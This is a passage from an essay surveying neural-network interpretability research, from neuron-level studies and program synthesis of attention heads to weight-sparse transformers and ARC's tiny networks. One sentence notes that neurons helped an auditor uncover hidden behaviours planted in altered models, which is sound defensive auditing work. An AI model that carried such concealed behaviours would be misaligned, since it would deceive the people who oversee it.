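A symbolic or probabilistic model might also need fewer parameters than a neural network with the same abilities. Byrnes finds this plausible but argues that its value depends on scale. A model with 5 parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but people can't read a model with a trillion parameters or one with a quadrillion. He expects a system with human-level general intelligence to be closer to the second case.

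The ratio is the same in both pairs, but the reading times are very different. At one parameter a second, a person would need five seconds and 83 minutes to read the small models, and about 32,000 years and 32 million years to read the large ones. Byrnes assumes that the parameters have no labels and that people would have to work out what they mean. Good modules would weaken his conclusion, but someone would first have to find a way to learn them.

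### What single neurons mean

While this debate went on, neural networks became easier to read. Researchers had found that many neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Researchers therefore often trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a larger set of cleaner features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as these features did, so the second network may be unnecessary.

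*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

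Cammarata attributes much of the apparent confusion to the way neurons develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the middle one. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

The most relevant evidence on whether models are hard to interpret because the world is complex comes from InceptionV1, an old image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture while keeping the model size and training data the same made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, so at least some of the difficulty had come from the design.

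A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents described neurons in another Qwen model, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a passage would activate a given neuron. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the Qwen model's specialised sub-networks, which increased its prediction loss by only 2.9%.

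Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John, so its role was clear only from its output.

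Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. People can therefore read such a fact, but they can't correct it by changing one word, as they can with `colour(sky, yellow)`. In *Part 2* of the same work, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

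Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, someone still has to work out what they do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about a hundred eight-hour days to read the larger number for a single token. The number rose with model size in every family, but by much less in some, and only 1.4-fold in Granite.

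In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), wants the descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model, because unexpected behaviour is the main reason to look inside a model. A simple test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than the prompt alone does. This comparison matters because, in Poché and colleagues' experiments, language models could often predict a classifier's answers without using the explanation.

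### Turning networks into programs

Some researchers translate parts of a network into ordinary code. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which words in the text to draw on. A language model receives a summary of a head's behaviour and writes Python programs to reproduce that behaviour from the text alone. The researchers keep the programs that match the head best on new text.

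Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads in three models, the largest of which was Llama-3B. The median overlap between the programs' patterns and the heads' real patterns was as high as 70% on simple stories. Overlap is what two patterns share divided by everything either includes, so if a head selects words 1, 2 and 3 and a program selects words 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 50%.

When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity rose by 16% on average in the best case. The models still did well on several sets of questions, but they were worse at predicting text, even though three quarters of the heads were unchanged. The programs also describe only which words a head selects. They leave out the neurons, to which Shone and Dunlap traced the model's facts.

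Another approach is to design the network so that it is easier to translate. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from the Discrete Transformer, a network built for this purpose. This avoids some of the guesswork, but the method does not work directly on existing language models.

### Comparing systems of equal ability

Five formulas about Tom's family are naturally easier to read than a language model, which can do far more. A fair comparison needs two systems that do the same job equally well. COMPAS and Rudin's list come close, but they make only one kind of prediction.

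Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the nearest thing to a fair comparison for language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary, dense one that predicted code about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained, called a circuit, was on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in the dense one.

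One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From reading this circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to misjudge the depth. If two brackets each contribute 1, for example, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred. When they tested long lists, the full model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

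Individual weights can be readable in such models too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. By contrast, nobody could say what −0.7 stood for in Tom's nine-number network.

The sparse models show that two systems can predict equally well and differ greatly in how readable they are. This counts against the strongest version of the argument about the world. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. The researchers chose the three circuits they examined by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each still took about a day to examine. They also accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have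 no simple description.

Even a network that needs almost no knowledge of the world can be hard to interpret. *AlgZoo* (2026), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple problems. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do but could not fully explain the network. In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton still described networks of this kind as remarkably hard to interpret.

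ARC's researchers also built a network by hand for the same task. For each position, it calculates the largest of the other nine numbers. With only the three numbers 3, 9 and 5, these values would be 9, 5 and 9, so leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. The network has the same design as the trained one, with 22 neurons and 726 parameters, and is 99% accurate. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, but much easier to explain. People chose the role of each of its neurons, whereas training determined those roles in the other network. Neither the task nor the number of parameters accounts for the difference in how easy the two are to explain.

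ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter than Cammarata's. It requires researchers to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as well as they could by running it on examples with the same amount of computing. ARC met this standard for a network with ten parameters, correctly predicting an error rate of about one in 13,000. Cammarata can therefore be right that most neurons have one main job even if a network of 16 neurons remains partly unexplained by ARC's standard.

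All these comparisons are between small neural networks. Nobody has built a symbolic system that predicts text as well as a large language model, so 1a3orn's claim that such a system would be just as hard to read is untested. 1a3orn treats the long failure to build general intelligence without large numbers of simple connected units as evidence that it can't be done. That failure is a good reason to doubt that a symbolic system could become as capable as a language model, but it doesn't show how readable such a symbolic system would be.
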